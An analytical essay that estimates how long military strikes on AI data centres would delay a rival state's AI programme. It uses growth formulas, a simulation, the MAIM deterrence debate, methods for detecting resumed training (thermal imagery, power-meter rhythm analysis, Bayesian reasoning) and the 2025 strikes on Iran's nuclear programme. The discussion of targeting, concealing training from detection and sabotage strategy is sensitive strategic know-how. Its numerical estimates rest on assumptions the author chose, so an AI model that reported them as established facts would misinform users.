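Here g is the continuous growth rate, which for 2.5-fold growth is ln 2.5, or about 0.92. The lag is how far back along the baseline one has to go to find a stock as small as the present one. Setting the baseline stock at time t − lag equal to the stock after the strike gives

lag = −ln(1 − f × e^(−gt)) ÷ g

If the strike destroys 90 per cent of the chips, the lag is about 2.5 years on the first day, six months after one year and two months after two years. The lag shrinks because the number of destroyed chips stays the same while the baseline stock grows. After two years, the destroyed chips would have made up only about 14 per cent of that stock.

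The first of those numbers, two and a half years, is how long ago the rival last had so few chips. At the assumed growth rate, the rival would regain its old stock in only about eight months, because each year's deliveries are much larger than the previous year's. A government that claimed to have set its rival back two and a half years would therefore be right in one sense, but could mislead people about how long recovery would take.

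The setback to a given milestone is therefore much smaller than the first-day lag. If the milestone requires a certain stock of chips and the programme would have had them T years after the strike,

setback = ln(1 + f × e^(−gT)) ÷ g

The table gives the result in months.

| Share destroyed | Milestone due at once | Due in six months | Due in one year | Due in two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 per cent | 4.4 | 3.0 | 1.9 | 0.8 |
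| 90 per cent | 8.4 | 5.9 | 4.0 | 1.8 |
| 100 per cent | 9.1 | 6.4 | 4.4 | 1.9 |

Even if the strike destroyed every chip, as in the bottom row, the programme would lose at most nine months. A stock that grows 2.5-fold a year doubles in nine months, so in that time the developer would receive as many chips as it had before the strike.

The two measures also differ in how sensitive they are to errors in the damage assessment. Suppose the attacker believes it destroyed 90 per cent of the chips but actually destroyed 95 per cent. The lag on the first day rises from 2.5 years to 3.3, because half as many chips survived, while the setback to a milestone that was due in a year rises by less than a week. Estimating the first-day lag therefore requires a very accurate count of the surviving chips, which are the ones the attacker knows least about. A rougher count is enough to estimate the setback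 to a distant milestone, but that estimate depends heavily on the growth rate.

The estimated delay depends heavily on the growth rate. A 90 per cent loss delays a milestone due in a year by four months if the stock grows 2.5-fold a year. The delay is less than two months if the stock grows fourfold, as Epoch AI estimates OpenAI's did, and nearly 14 months if it grows by only half each year. The same strike would therefore most delay a programme that struggles to get new chips. That may describe China's, but its growth rate is hard to estimate because of uncertainty about smuggling and exports.

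### What the formula leaves out

The assumption that deliveries continue is the most fragile one. A developer whose main site is out of action may have nowhere with enough power and cooling to install new chips for a year or more. Investors may withdraw, or other countries may stop selling it chips. If deliveries stop for six months and then resume on the old schedule, shifted back by six months, every milestone slips by a further six months. A milestone due in a year would be ten months late instead of four. This extra delay doesn't shrink over time, unlike the delay from losing the original chips.

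The formula also treats a milestone as a matter of how many chips the developer has on a certain day. That suits a single very large training run. Much research depends instead on all the computing that the developer has done so far, through thousands of experiments. The destroyed chips would have gone on working, so the computing they would have done accumulates as a loss. If the stock had been growing at the same rate for many years before the strike,

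lag in total computing done = −ln(1 − f × g × t × e^(−gt)) ÷ g

For a 90 per cent loss, this lag starts at zero because the strike cannot undo completed experiments. It peaks at a little over five months about 13 months after the strike, and two years after the strike it is still four months. By this measure, the strike does less harm at first, but the harm lasts longer. The delay to a real programme probably falls between the two measures.

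Better software reduces the setback further. Researchers keep finding ways to train an equally capable model with fewer operations. Forecasters account for both this and the growth in chips with effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by how efficiently the software uses it. If, for example, efficiency triples each year while the stock of chips grows 2.5-fold, effective compute grows 7.5-fold. A 90 per cent loss then sets the developer back by just under 14 months on the first day, instead of 2.5 years with chip growth alone. A milestone due in a year slips by about two months instead of four.

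Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* provides a rough check with its rule of thumb that a tenfold advantage in compute equals a lead of one to two years. A developer that has lost 90 per cent of its chips has a tenth of its baseline compute, so the rule would put it one to two years behind. The version with better software gives 14 months, which is within that range, but the version with chips alone gives 2.5 years, which is well outside it. The agreement is only weak support for the 14-month estimate, because the rule describes a lasting disadvantage between two countries rather than a sudden loss that new deliveries replace, and because the tripling is an assumption chosen for the example.

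Software progress would probably slow too, because researchers need chips to test their ideas, and any AI systems that do part of the research run on the same chips. If software progress stopped for six months while the developer rebuilt, the setback to the one-year milestone would rise from about two months to five. Nobody seems to have measured how much a developer's software progress slows when it loses most of its computing capacity, and the question matters more as AI systems do more of the research.

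### Pooling what survives

The leading developer may have lost little compute even if the national loss is large. Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025 imply that the largest American developer used about an eighth of the compute in the United States. A government could restore that developer's compute by taking chips from other users.

Suppose a country has 100 units of compute, of which the leading developer has 12.5. A strike destroys the same share of everyone's chips, and the government then gives the leading developer nine-tenths of what remains.

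| Share destroyed nationally | Units surviving | Leading developer's units after pooling | Compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 50 | 45 | 3.6 times |
| 80 per cent | 20 | 18 | 1.4 times |
| 90 per cent | 10 | 9 | 0.7 times |

The strike would have to destroy about 86 per cent of the country's compute before the leading developer ended up with less than it started with. If the government also kept giving that developer most of the new chips, the developer would soon be ahead of its baseline.

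This is close to a best case for the defender. The scattered chips could take over experiments far more easily than they could join one large training run, and some would be of the wrong type. Owners might go to court, and their customers would lose services that the wider economy depends on. The government would also need time to reallocate the chips. But the example shows that a calculation from the national stock can show a delay when the strike would actually speed up the developer the attacker is worried about, because destroying most of the country's chips would give the government a reason to hand the rest to that one laboratory.

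### A simulation with changing software

A 2026 simulation combines several of these effects. It calculates when the United States and China would reach a target amount of effective compute, with and without an attack. The target could be, for example, the amount a developer might need to build superintelligence.

The author takes the growth of the world's AI compute from someone else's forecast, and each country's share of it and how it is spread over sites from Epoch AI's data. China starts with about 14 per cent of the world total, but the author assumes that tighter export restrictions reduce this to 9 per cent by the date of the attack. A separate model calculates how quickly software improves. More chips speed up that improvement because researchers can run more experiments and AI systems do more of the research. The author then varies how much compute the attacker destroys, whether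 the damage happens once or continues, whether it also reduces later deliveries, and whether the government pools the surviving chips.

Extensive attacks led to an estimated delay of roughly one to five years. For an attack in the last year before superintelligence, no scenario produced a delay of more than three years. Pooling compute nearly cancelled the effect of some large attacks, and after smaller ones it could leave the leading developer with more compute than it would have had without the attack. The author concludes that force might delay a rival by a few years but not indefinitely, and that an attack on that scale against a nuclear-armed country would be enormously difficult to carry out.

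These delays of one to five years are much longer than the four months in the simple calculation because they cover much more extensive damage. The formula covers one attack on existing chips, with all later deliveries intact. In the simulation, such an attack also had very little effect on the overall timeline.

The reliability of the range depends on two of its assumptions. The first is that the defender spends whatever it takes to keep to its original building schedule, regardless of what investors and insurers do. The delay would be longer if the defender slowed down, and shorter if it spent more than it had planned in response to the strike. A government under attack could do either, and a model of chips probably can't predict which.

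Second, software progress follows the chosen model, in which AI research speeds itself up as the target approaches. When effective compute is growing very fast, a given loss causes a shorter delay, which helps explain why late attacks delay progress so little. Under an assumption of slower, steadier progress, the same attack would cause a longer delay, and superintelligence would also arrive much later. The simulation also assumes that efficiency gains apply equally at every scale, so a method that halves the compute needed for a small model does the same for the largest. If many gains appear only on very large clusters, a developer without them would benefit less and take longer to recover.

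The three-year ceiling therefore depends on one view of how AI will develop. It's still more useful than an unexplained guess of "years", because a reader who disagrees with an assumption can see roughly whether changing it would raise or lower the estimate.

### Whether delay is enough

Critics of MAIM, the proposal that states deter one another by threatening sabotage, argue that strikes would delay a rival's AI project without preventing it. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, point out that a developer can rebuild destroyed data centres and move its training to other facilities. They expect AI projects to depend less on particular buildings as distributed training improves, and suggest that a state could put its data centres underground if it were motivated enough. They contrast sabotage with nuclear retaliation, which both sides expect to succeed if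 anyone orders it.

A MIRI essay by Abecassis comes to a similar conclusion and considers what it means for deterrence. A state can deter by denial, threatening to make the forbidden project fail, or by punishment, threatening enough harm beyond the project that even success would leave the other side worse off. Threatening to sabotage an AI project is deterrence by denial, but the project would probably survive, so the attacker is only threatening a delay. Abecassis doubts that this would stop a state that believes the winner will dominate the world permanently. To deter such a state, the attacker would also have to threaten its other assets, which makes a wider war more likely.

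He admits that his evidence on whether strikes can halt a programme is thin. It consists of tabletop exercises he has encountered, in which players act as governments and developers. The American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects, and both kept developing AI at a slower pace. He had not yet seen an exercise in which espionage, cyberattacks or even physical strikes stopped development altogether. The players don't have to rebuild a real data centre, and the game's designers decide how much damage a strike does.

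The arithmetic supports the critics' view that attacks delay a programme rather than end it, and this holds for much more than a single strike. If an attacker somehow kept a programme at one-tenth of its baseline stock forever, by destroying 90 per cent of its existing chips and of all new ones, the remaining tenth would still grow 2.5-fold a year. The programme would always be 2.5 years behind, so a milestone due in one year would arrive in three and a half. The programme would be denied the milestone altogether only if something stopped the growth itself, and the formula includes nothing that does. A government could stop it by giving up, perhaps because it had run out of money or reached an agreement.

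Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answer several of these criticisms by arguing that frontier AI projects are vulnerable to sabotage now. The projects need billions of dollars of hardware in data centres that are too large and hot to put underground easily. Security at most laboratories is lax, and a powerful state could interrupt the supply of the best chips for months or years. A developer could protect itself against all this, but only by putting in a lot of time and effort that its competitors would put into research.

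This is an incomplete reply to the claim that strikes can only delay. It supports a high value of f, the share that an attack might destroy, but at 2.5-fold growth, even an f of 1 delays a milestone due in a year by less than five months, as long as deliveries continue. The point about supply matters more because it challenges the assumption that deliveries would continue. An interruption of "months or years" would add roughly its own length to the setback. That would still be a delay, though, and the two don't estimate how long it would last.

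The argument about the cost of protection holds up better. Suppose the fear of attack leads a developer to spend a fifth of its budget on shelters, guards and backup equipment, which leaves it with 80 per cent of its baseline compute. It then stays about three months behind its baseline for as long as it keeps spending this way. In the stock calculation, a strike that destroyed 90 per cent of its chips would leave it less far behind than that after two years. A threat that nobody carries out could therefore delay a developer more in the long run than a very destructive attack, although the developer might decide that the threat was a bluff and spend nothing on protection.

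Hendrycks and Khoja also reject the critics' standard of success, arguing that MAIM can be useful without preventing superintelligence. They hope it will delay the most destabilising projects for some years, until states can agree on a system with inspections. Even if a rival continues, escalating threats can push it away from the riskiest methods. Hendrycks and Khoja worry most about an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human involvement. If the rival responds by hardening its sites and refusing to talk, other states learn something about its intentions.

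The usefulness of a few months' delay depends on the attacker's goal. Wildeford and Delaney estimated that China was about six months behind the United States in 2025. A four-month setback to the leader alone would shrink that gap to two months, which could matter a great deal to a state that fears being dominated. An attacker who wants time for safety work would gain four months at most.

A gap measured in months can also mislead. A reader commenting on Wildeford and Delaney's article argues that if AI research speeds up sharply, a short lead in time can become a large lead in capability, so two months might be enough to dominate a rival. The same acceleration makes it harder to intervene in time. Abecassis warns that a recursion could move too fast for other states to detect and respond to, while Hendrycks and Khoja think most projections allow months or years. If Hendrycks and Khoja are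 right, a four-month setback could come early enough to matter. A strike during a recursion might also do more harm than the formula suggests, because the AI systems doing the research need the chips that the strike destroys.

Hendrycks and Khoja describe another objection, made by Iskander Rehman and his colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, who argue that a state that gives up its AI programme to avoid an attack loses about as much as if it had been attacked, so it may as well continue. The estimates of delay strengthen this objection, because a state that stops loses the whole programme for certain, while one that continues may be struck and lose a few months. If delay were the only downside, continuing would be the better choice in nearly every case. Hendrycks and Khoja's reply depends on other downsides, such as the resources spent on hardening and the risk that the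 other side escalates. They may be right that these would be enough, but then most of the deterrence comes from something other than damage to the AI programme, which is close to what Abecassis concluded.

Delaney later estimated the odds. He counts an attack, or a series of attacks, as successful if it delays the target's AI development by at least six months. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China expects an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If it does, and the United States leads, he gives a 60 per cent chance that China would act and cause at least that much delay. He puts the chance that the United States would back down at 60 per cent. Multiplying the three figures gives about a 25 per cent chance that all of this would happen and slow AI development by six months or more.

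Delaney's threshold is demanding by the simple formula. At 2.5-fold growth, an attacker would need to destroy about 58 per cent of the chips to cause a six-month delay, even for a milestone that was due at once. If the milestone was more than about seven months away, destroying every chip would not be enough. The interrupted training run also falls short, since with no surviving copy it was 171 days late, a little under six months. Delaney allows for repeated and much wider attacks, so these results don't contradict his 60 per cent. But anyone who shares his estimate has to expect either such attacks or a victim that chooses to slow down.

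Over several years, better software could weaken the threat of a strike even if attackers became no less capable. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that as algorithms, hardware and distributed training improve, developers will at some point no longer need big data centres to train models more capable than today's best. If efficiency triples each year, a model that needs 100,000 chips today could be trained in the same time on about 3,700 after three years. Many more sites could hold 3,700 chips than 100,000, and the attacker might not know about most of them.

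How much this matters depends on what the attacker fears. The leading developers would use better software to build even more capable models, which might still need enormous sites. A state that cares about its position relative to a rival could then still have large sites to threaten. A state that fears a fixed level of capability, whoever reaches it, has a worse problem, because the number of chips needed to reach that level keeps falling.

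Most of the quantities that would decide the argument are still unknown. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) includes them in a list of about 400 research questions, which ask how effective the main methods of sabotage would be, and how long a country would need to make its own AI chips, build a data centre or reach a given level of capability from different starting points. Barnett and Scher say that thinking about a world of mutual sabotage is at an early stage, and worry that such a world would be stable only while states could both see and disrupt one another's projects. Wildeford and Delaney think this uncertainty would also affect the attacker. A government unsure what a strike would achieve may decide that it isn't worth the risk of retaliation, and if its rival expects this, the threat of a strike will no longer deter the rival.

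## Detecting that training has resumed

An attacker can test an estimate of delay by watching for the rival to start training again. Analysts must find out whether the struck site is running and whether the developer has continued the work elsewhere. The second is harder to check, because the work could be in any data centre the developer can use.

Training can resume elsewhere months before the struck site is working again. In the earlier example of an interrupted run, the developer resumes training at a half-speed second site 21 days after the strike and finishes about 60 days later. By then, even a fast repair of serious damage at the struck site would need more than another month. An attacker who watched only that site would see an inactive building until after the model was finished.

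### Signs of life at the struck site

Repair work starts months before the machines do, so it gives plenty of warning. The Federation of American Scientists finds ordinary satellite images better suited to following construction than to monitoring a finished site, where little changes on the outside. Cars in the car park show only that staff are probably there. Construction doesn't prove that training will resume, because the owner may be rebuilding to serve customers, and a completed building may stand empty for a while. In March 2026, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026) listed four buildings as roofed and structurally complete, but could not confirm that they were operating.

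The owner's announcements can't fill that gap. On 21 April 2025 Khazna, the company building the data centre in Ajman, announced that its steel structures were complete. But an image taken on 3 April shows that workers had not yet finished laying the foundations, and the Federation of American Scientists judges that the steel was only nearing completion in August. Khazna may have meant something else, or may have wanted good publicity.

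Once the cooling plant is in place, analysts can use Epoch AI's method to estimate a site's capacity from its cooling equipment. In the two cases where Epoch AI obtained the true cooling capacity, its estimates were almost exactly right. For example, it calculated 210.5 megawatts from seven cooling towers at a Google site in Omaha, which nearly matched the figure in a permit. Where it had only another estimate for comparison, its results were between 77 and 118 per cent of that value. Those figures slightly overstate the method's accuracy, because Epoch AI had adjusted its model to fit the same data. The estimate can also be badly wrong if the analyst misidentifies the type of equipment. Epoch AI first calculated 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, which was unrealistic for a building of that size, and later learned that it had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers.

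Even if accurate, this estimate only covers what the plant could do. Ordinary images don't show whether the fans are turning, or how fast. SynMax's *From land clearing to thermal signatures* describes a drone survey of a 50-megawatt building with a reported start date of October 2025. The roof was covered with cooling units, all of them cold. A struck data centre with undamaged chillers could also look ready to run while sitting idle. An analyst could also overlook a working site, since Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of AI chips.

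Heat is a much better sign that machines are on. The British company SatVu (2025) published a 3.5-metre-resolution thermal satellite image of a bitcoin-mining centre in Texas, and says it clearly shows which parts of the site are active and which are dormant. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a 2025 catalogue of monitoring methods, suggests steady temperature as another clue, because a working data centre's chips run constantly and may keep it within a narrow range all day.

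Heat appears as soon as the machines draw power, so the delay in detecting it depends mainly on when a satellite next passes overhead in clear weather. The closest public example of detecting a restart this way is from an oil refinery. SatVu's *First light, real insight* (2026) reports that the company's satellite recorded activity at a Cuban refinery two days before the government announced the first products refined there from domestic crude.

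SatVu, which sells these images, gives no error rate for either case. Commercial coverage is also thin. Payload's *SatVu Positions Thermal Imaging as the Missing EO Layer* reports that the company's first satellite failed about six months into its mission and that more than two years passed before the next one was working. An attacking state presumably has better sensors. But testing repaired equipment also heats a hall, so the roof may be warm weeks before any useful computing starts.

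### Searching for the work elsewhere

Thermal images are of little use for searching a whole country. One SatVu scene covers 16 square kilometres, according to the company's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion*. China covers about 9.6 million square kilometres, so imaging all of it once would take some 600,000 scenes.

Software can search ordinary images faster. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports a test by the researcher Joshua Clymer, whose program recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in his sample and missed every one below. Ten megawatts is enough for about 10,000 H100 chips. The threshold is rough because it rests on only four missed sites, but it has a physical explanation. A site with 10,000 chips usually needs large cooling towers or chillers that look odd beside a fairly small building. A site with 1,000 chips can use the kind of chiller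 found on hospitals and supermarkets, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container.

Sales records also narrow the search. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI data that link 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect investigators could trace many of the others, leaving around a million unaccounted for. They conclude that nobody can rule out a deliberately hidden site of 10,000 or even 100,000 chips, although the larger one would be hard to conceal.

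A hidden site at the lower end of that range would be a poor place to continue a large run. If the interrupted run had 30 days left on 100,000 chips, the developer would need 300 days to finish it on 10,000 chips of the same type.

The developer could more easily resume training at a large, well-known data centre. It would need no new building or chillers there, and the roof was already warm before the strike, so satellite images could show the site without revealing that training had resumed.

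### What power use can reveal

A data centre's total electricity use, like its heat, isn't enough to identify AI work. The electricity company can see a steady load of 10 megawatts, but AI isn't the only possible source. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above that size worldwide, and bitcoin mines, smelters, paper mills and chemical works also run day and night.

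The pattern of power use within each second is more distinctive. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate together, then pause together about once a second to exchange their corrections, and the site's power use rises and falls with them. When the same chips serve customers, requests arrive and finish at different times, so the chips usually have no common rhythm.

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents software that looks for this rhythm and follows it when it drifts. In simulated five-minute recordings, the software recognised at least 96 per cent of training runs that the operator had not disguised. It raised a false alarm on 1 per cent of recordings from a site that mainly served customers. A day contains 288 such recordings, so a site with no large run would set off about three false alarms daily. A stricter test combines the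 recordings to judge a whole day.

These results depend on a meter that takes at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. When Kimpson and colleagues averaged over a full second, the detection rate fell to 32 per cent. An electricity company's ordinary records average over much longer periods, so they would not show the rhythm. Kimpson and colleagues designed the method for inspectors enforcing an agreement, who could clamp a meter to the site's supply cable. An attacker would have to install one secretly or persuade somebody with access to do it.

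The data are also simulated, because operators keep measurements of whole facilities private. The model of training is based on published measurements of chips and data centres, but Kimpson and colleagues had to build their own model of a site serving customers and have not checked it against real recordings. Some ordinary work may be harder to distinguish from training than their simulation suggests. For example, large batches of requests processed overnight and programs unrelated to AI can both produce a similar rhythm.

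A developer can hide the rhythm, but doing so appears to take much more compute. The best disguise that Kimpson and colleagues tested escaped detection in 13 per cent of simulated day-long runs. In experiments with a very small model, the disguised run needed 93 per cent more compute to reach the same result. Nobody has shown that a frontier model would need as much extra compute. If it did, the work left in the earlier example would take about 117 days at the half-speed site instead of 60.5, and the total delay would rise from 51.5 days to 108, so the developer would lose more time by hiding than it had lost in the strike.

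### Why a busy data centre may not be training

An attacker needs to know whether a facility's chips are training models or serving customers, and for whom, but heat and total power use show only that the chips are working. SatVu's image of a bitcoin mine in Texas shows heat from the parts that were working, and an AI data centre would release heat in much the same way.

Several companies may also share a site. Epoch AI lists Anthropic, SpaceXAI and the coding-software company Cursor as users of Colossus 2. Even if every chiller there were running, an analyst couldn't tell from the heat which of the three was using the computers. Epoch AI says the arrangements between AI developers and the cloud companies that rent to them are often secret.

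If the developer moved chips from serving customers to training, the change might be visible. Customer demand tends to be higher by day than by night, while a training run continues around the clock, so the site's power use could become steadier. The developer might also limit how much customers can use its models, and they would complain publicly within hours. But a developer that had lost some of its capacity to serve customers in the strike would impose the same limits even if it weren't training. Steadier power use could equally mean that it was running other work at night.

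Even with proof that a site is training, an analyst would need evidence that the work was the interrupted run or its successor, and not a smaller job. Developers constantly run experiments and adjust finished models, and Kimpson and colleagues accept that their method would detect that work too.

### Orders, staff and new models

Equipment orders can reveal a recovery long before it happens. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 study of how states could check compliance, suggests searching suppliers' public statements and private documents for signs of hidden sites, because data centres contain many specialised components besides chips. An order for a large transformer might come two years before the site that needs it can run. But the same order could be for an expansion planned before the strike, and a developer that uses its own stock doesn't have to order anything.

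A person inside the project could tell an intelligence service much more. An engineer might know the day the run resumed, the checkpoint it started from and how many chips it was using, none of which can be seen from above. Such a report could arrive within hours of the restart, or the service might never find anyone willing to provide it. The informant may also be lying, or may honestly describe a different project. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* argues that whistleblower programmes could be effective even if a developer split its work over fairly small clusters, which would make site inspections less useful.

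Watching where staff go is easier but reveals less. If technicians return to the struck site, someone is probably repairing it. If engineers move to another city, they may be preparing a run there or may want to be out of range of the next attack. Many engineers can also restart a run from home.

A new model is the best evidence that training took place, but it is also the last evidence to appear. In the example, the developer can't release the finished model until about 60 days after the run resumes, and safety tests and further adjustments would take more time. The developer could also release a model it had trained before the strike, which would make the recovery look faster than it was. If the project is military, outsiders may never see the model.

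### How much silence is worth

An attacker will often find none of these signs. An analyst can then use Bayes' rule to update the probability that training has resumed, provided they can estimate how likely finding no signs would be if it had resumed and if it had not.

Suppose that some weeks after the strike, analysts think there is a 50 per cent chance that training has resumed. If it has, they expect to see no sign of it with probability 0.6. If it hasn't, they expect to see none with probability 0.95, because about one time in 20 something else will look like a restart. They look, and find nothing:

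probability of resumption = (0.5 × 0.6) ÷ (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 39 per cent

The search has lowered the probability from 50 to 39 per cent. These numbers are invented, but the table uses the same starting probability and rate of false alarms to show how good the search would have to be before finding nothing became reassuring.

| Chance of seeing a sign if training has resumed | Probability of resumption when no sign appears |
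|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 49 per cent |
| 40 per cent (the example) | 39 per cent |
| 80 per cent | 17 per cent |
| 95 per cent | 5 per cent |

A figure of 80 or 95 per cent may be realistic for the struck site if the thermal images are good. If the run has moved to a busy data centre elsewhere, the true figure could be nearer to 10 per cent.

Finding a sign would change the estimate much more, raising the probability from 50 to 89 per cent in the example. But the result depends heavily on the starting estimate. In the first days after a strike, analysts might give only a 10 per cent chance that training has already resumed, and the same sign would then raise it to just 47 per cent. A government that ordered a second strike on that evidence would more likely than not be acting on a false alarm. If analysts began at 90 per cent, perhaps because they assumed that a checkpoint and plenty of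 spare chips had survived, finding no sign would lower their estimate only to 85 per cent.

Further months of silence may add little evidence that training has not resumed, because the searches probably fail for the same reason each time. If each month's search were independent, three silent months would reduce the probability in the example to 20 per cent. Suppose instead that there is a 60 per cent chance that a resumed run is at a site where the analysts' methods would never detect it, and that they would nearly always notice a run anywhere else. The first search again leaves the probability at 39 per cent, but three silent months reduce it only to 37.5 per cent. More months of the same images would not reduce it further. The analysts would need a different kind of source, such as a person or a meter, that could detect a run at the sites their methods miss.

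### Whether states can observe each other's progress

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist at Virginia Commonwealth University, argues more broadly that it is hard to watch a rival. Under MAIM, states have to notice a dangerous AI project before they can sabotage it, and Arnold thinks the people who proposed it underestimate how hard that is.

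His first reason is that chips, compute and data centres are unreliable measures of progress, because better algorithms or model designs can matter as much. He cites DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025 that cost much less to develop than leading American ones. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it surprised them. Progress may also come in sudden jumps, leaving little time to notice and respond. The work is spread over many laboratories, some with several sites. The spying needed to follow it can itself cause a crisis, particularly since an agent who can monitor a rival's research can usually steal it too.

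Arnold worries that the United States might see China stockpiling advanced chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a race to superintelligence and attack without cause. It might also miss a new model design and fail to act in time. He also expects states to spread false information that makes them look less advanced than they are.

The DeepSeek case is weaker evidence than it first appears. Officials were surprised by how good the model was for its cost, but someone may still have noticed DeepSeek training models. The case does support his point that counting chips can mislead, including after a strike. An analyst who correctly calculates that a developer has lost half its compute may still overestimate the delay if its researchers have just found a way to train with half as much.

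Disinformation may be a bigger problem after a strike than before one. In peacetime, a developer that needs investors and customers has reason to boast about its progress, which helps rivals track its work. Once it has been bombed for that progress, it has strong reason to stop publicizing it.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make conflict more likely, but reply that this is true of any race to superintelligence and that critics have mistaken a general danger for a fault in MAIM. Without MAIM, they argue, states would be just as badly informed and would have no agreed way to respond. They propose to reduce the problem with talks, technology that verifies where chips are, and AI-assisted inspections of data centres. They write that states won't hurry to accept such measures "without a strong cause", and think the threat of sabotage could provide one.

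Hendrycks and Khoja are right that abandoning MAIM would not make anyone's rivals easier to observe. But a policy of sabotage needs better information than a policy of waiting, because a state can't undo bombing the wrong data centre. They don't estimate how much their measures would reduce the errors. The power-meter results suggest that the reduction could be large where inspectors have access, since a meter on the cable can detect a rhythm that no satellite image shows.

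### Inspection after an attack

Hendrycks and Khoja describe states that accept inspection to avoid an attack. A state that has already been attacked would have reasons to refuse. Inspectors would learn which halls still worked and where the developer had moved its chips, and if that information reached the attacker, it could be used to choose targets for another strike. The government would also have to explain to its public why it was opening its laboratories to the country that had just bombed them, or to an international body that had failed to prevent the bombing. Iran restricted nuclear inspectors after the strikes of June 2025.

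A bombed state might agree to inspection if it had stopped training, because inspection would be the most convincing way to prove this and avoid a second strike. It might also trade access for an end to restrictions on chip imports, or for inspection of the attacker's own data centres. A neutral body could install meters and report only whether a large run was taking place, without disclosing where the surviving chips were. All this would be easier to arrange if the two sides had agreed on it before the attack.

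A refusal to admit inspectors would be only weak evidence that training has resumed. Suppose a state that has resumed training would refuse 95 per cent of the time, and one that hasn't would refuse 80 per cent of the time, out of anger or to hide how badly it has been hurt. If the attacker initially thought resumption was as likely as not, a refusal should raise its estimate only to 54 per cent.

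Inspecting the struck site would not be enough either, because the run could continue in another province while that site was idle. To establish that training had stopped, inspectors would need access to every large data centre the developer could use, including those of cloud companies and private customers uninvolved in the dispute. They would also need some right to visit sites the state had not declared. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists such visits as a method, along with checking building plans for hidden rooms. A government might admit inspectors to the struck site fairly soon after an attack, but letting them search the rest of the country would be a much larger concession.

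## What strikes on nuclear programmes show about such estimates

Governments have several times had to estimate how much time an attack cost a nuclear programme, but nobody has yet had to do this after a strike on a leading AI developer. In the nuclear cases, officials usually announced an estimate within days, and much better evidence sometimes came later from inspectors, archives or the target's own scientists. These cases therefore offer a rough test of how far to trust early estimates.

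Most estimates of how far strikes set back nuclear programmes concern uranium enrichment. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, and a weapon normally needs about 90 per cent. Centrifuges, which are fast-spinning cylinders, raise the share in stages, and the early stages take most of the work. By the standard formula, uranium at 60 per cent has already had about 98 per cent of the work needed to reach 90 per cent. A state that keeps its 60 per cent uranium can therefore lose most of its centrifuges and still be close to having the material for a weapon.

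### Iran in June 2025

Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025. On 22 June the United States struck the enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz, and a complex at Isfahan where Iran converted uranium into other chemical forms and stored some of its enriched uranium.

The first American estimate appeared a day later. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence arm, found that the strikes had set the programme back by only a few months, according to PBS's *New U.S. intelligence report suggests Iran's nuclear program only set back*, which carries the Associated Press story. Two people familiar with the DIA's report said it found the centrifuges largely intact. It also found that Iran had moved at least some of its highly enriched uranium before the strikes, and that the entrance to Fordow had collapsed but the underground structure had survived.

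The DIA attached strong warnings to its report. ABC News' *Early US intel assessment finds Trump-ordered strikes set back Iran's nuclear program* (2025) describes a disclaimer that a full assessment would need days to weeks of data and that the DIA had not coordinated its findings with other agencies. The agency publicly called the report preliminary and low-confidence. In the White House's *CNN Spews Fake News Based on Leaked Low-Confidence Intel* (2025), officials made the fair criticism that the report used intelligence from one day after the strike.

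Longer estimates soon followed. In *Statement from Director John Ratcliffe about Intelligence on Iran's Nuclear Program*, CIA director Ratcliffe (2025) cited a historically reliable source for the claim that Iran would need years to rebuild several key facilities. On the same day, the Israel Atomic Energy Commission's *Statement by the Prime Minister's Office* (2025) put the setback to Iran's ability to develop nuclear weapons at "many years". But Davenport's *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran's Nuclear Program* (2025) reports that Rafael Grossi, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, thought Iran could resume enrichment within months.

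On 2 July the Pentagon settled on a setback of one to two years. Two weeks later, Lubold, Kube and colleagues (2025) of NBC News described another US assessment, which covered each site separately, in *New U.S. Assessment Finds American Strikes Destroyed Only One of Three Iranian*. The assessment found that the strikes had largely destroyed Fordow, but that Iran might resume enrichment at the other two sites within several months.

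| Source of the estimate | Estimate | What it refers to |
|---|---|---|
| DIA, 23 June 2025 | a few months | setback to "the programme" |
| CIA director, 25 June | years | time to rebuild several key facilities |
| Israel Atomic Energy Commission, 25 June | many years | setback to developing nuclear weapons |
| Grossi, 29 June | a matter of months | time until some enrichment could resume |
| Pentagon, 2 July | one to two years | setback to "the programme" |
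| US assessment reported on 17 July | up to two years at Fordow, several months elsewhere | setback to enrichment at Fordow, time until it could resume elsewhere |

### Several questions, one headline

Many of these figures could be right at once. *Disentangling the Five Key Questions on Iran's Nuclear Program*, by two analysts at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, attributes much of the confusion to commentators who applied the answer to one question to another. Rebuilding the whole programme, it explains, would take longer than making one bomb from what survived. Grossi's "matter of months" referred to getting a few cascades of centrifuges spinning again, whereas Iran ran more than a hundred before the war.

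The CIA's estimate concerned a different step, converting enriched uranium from the gas compound that leaves the centrifuges into the metal a bomb needs. According to the Nashua Telegraph's *CIA chief told lawmakers Iran nuclear program set back years with strikes* (2025), Ratcliffe told lawmakers that Iran had lost its metal conversion plant, and an official said this took away its ability to build a bomb for years even if the uranium was intact. The estimate holds only if Iran had no second plant and would need years to build one.

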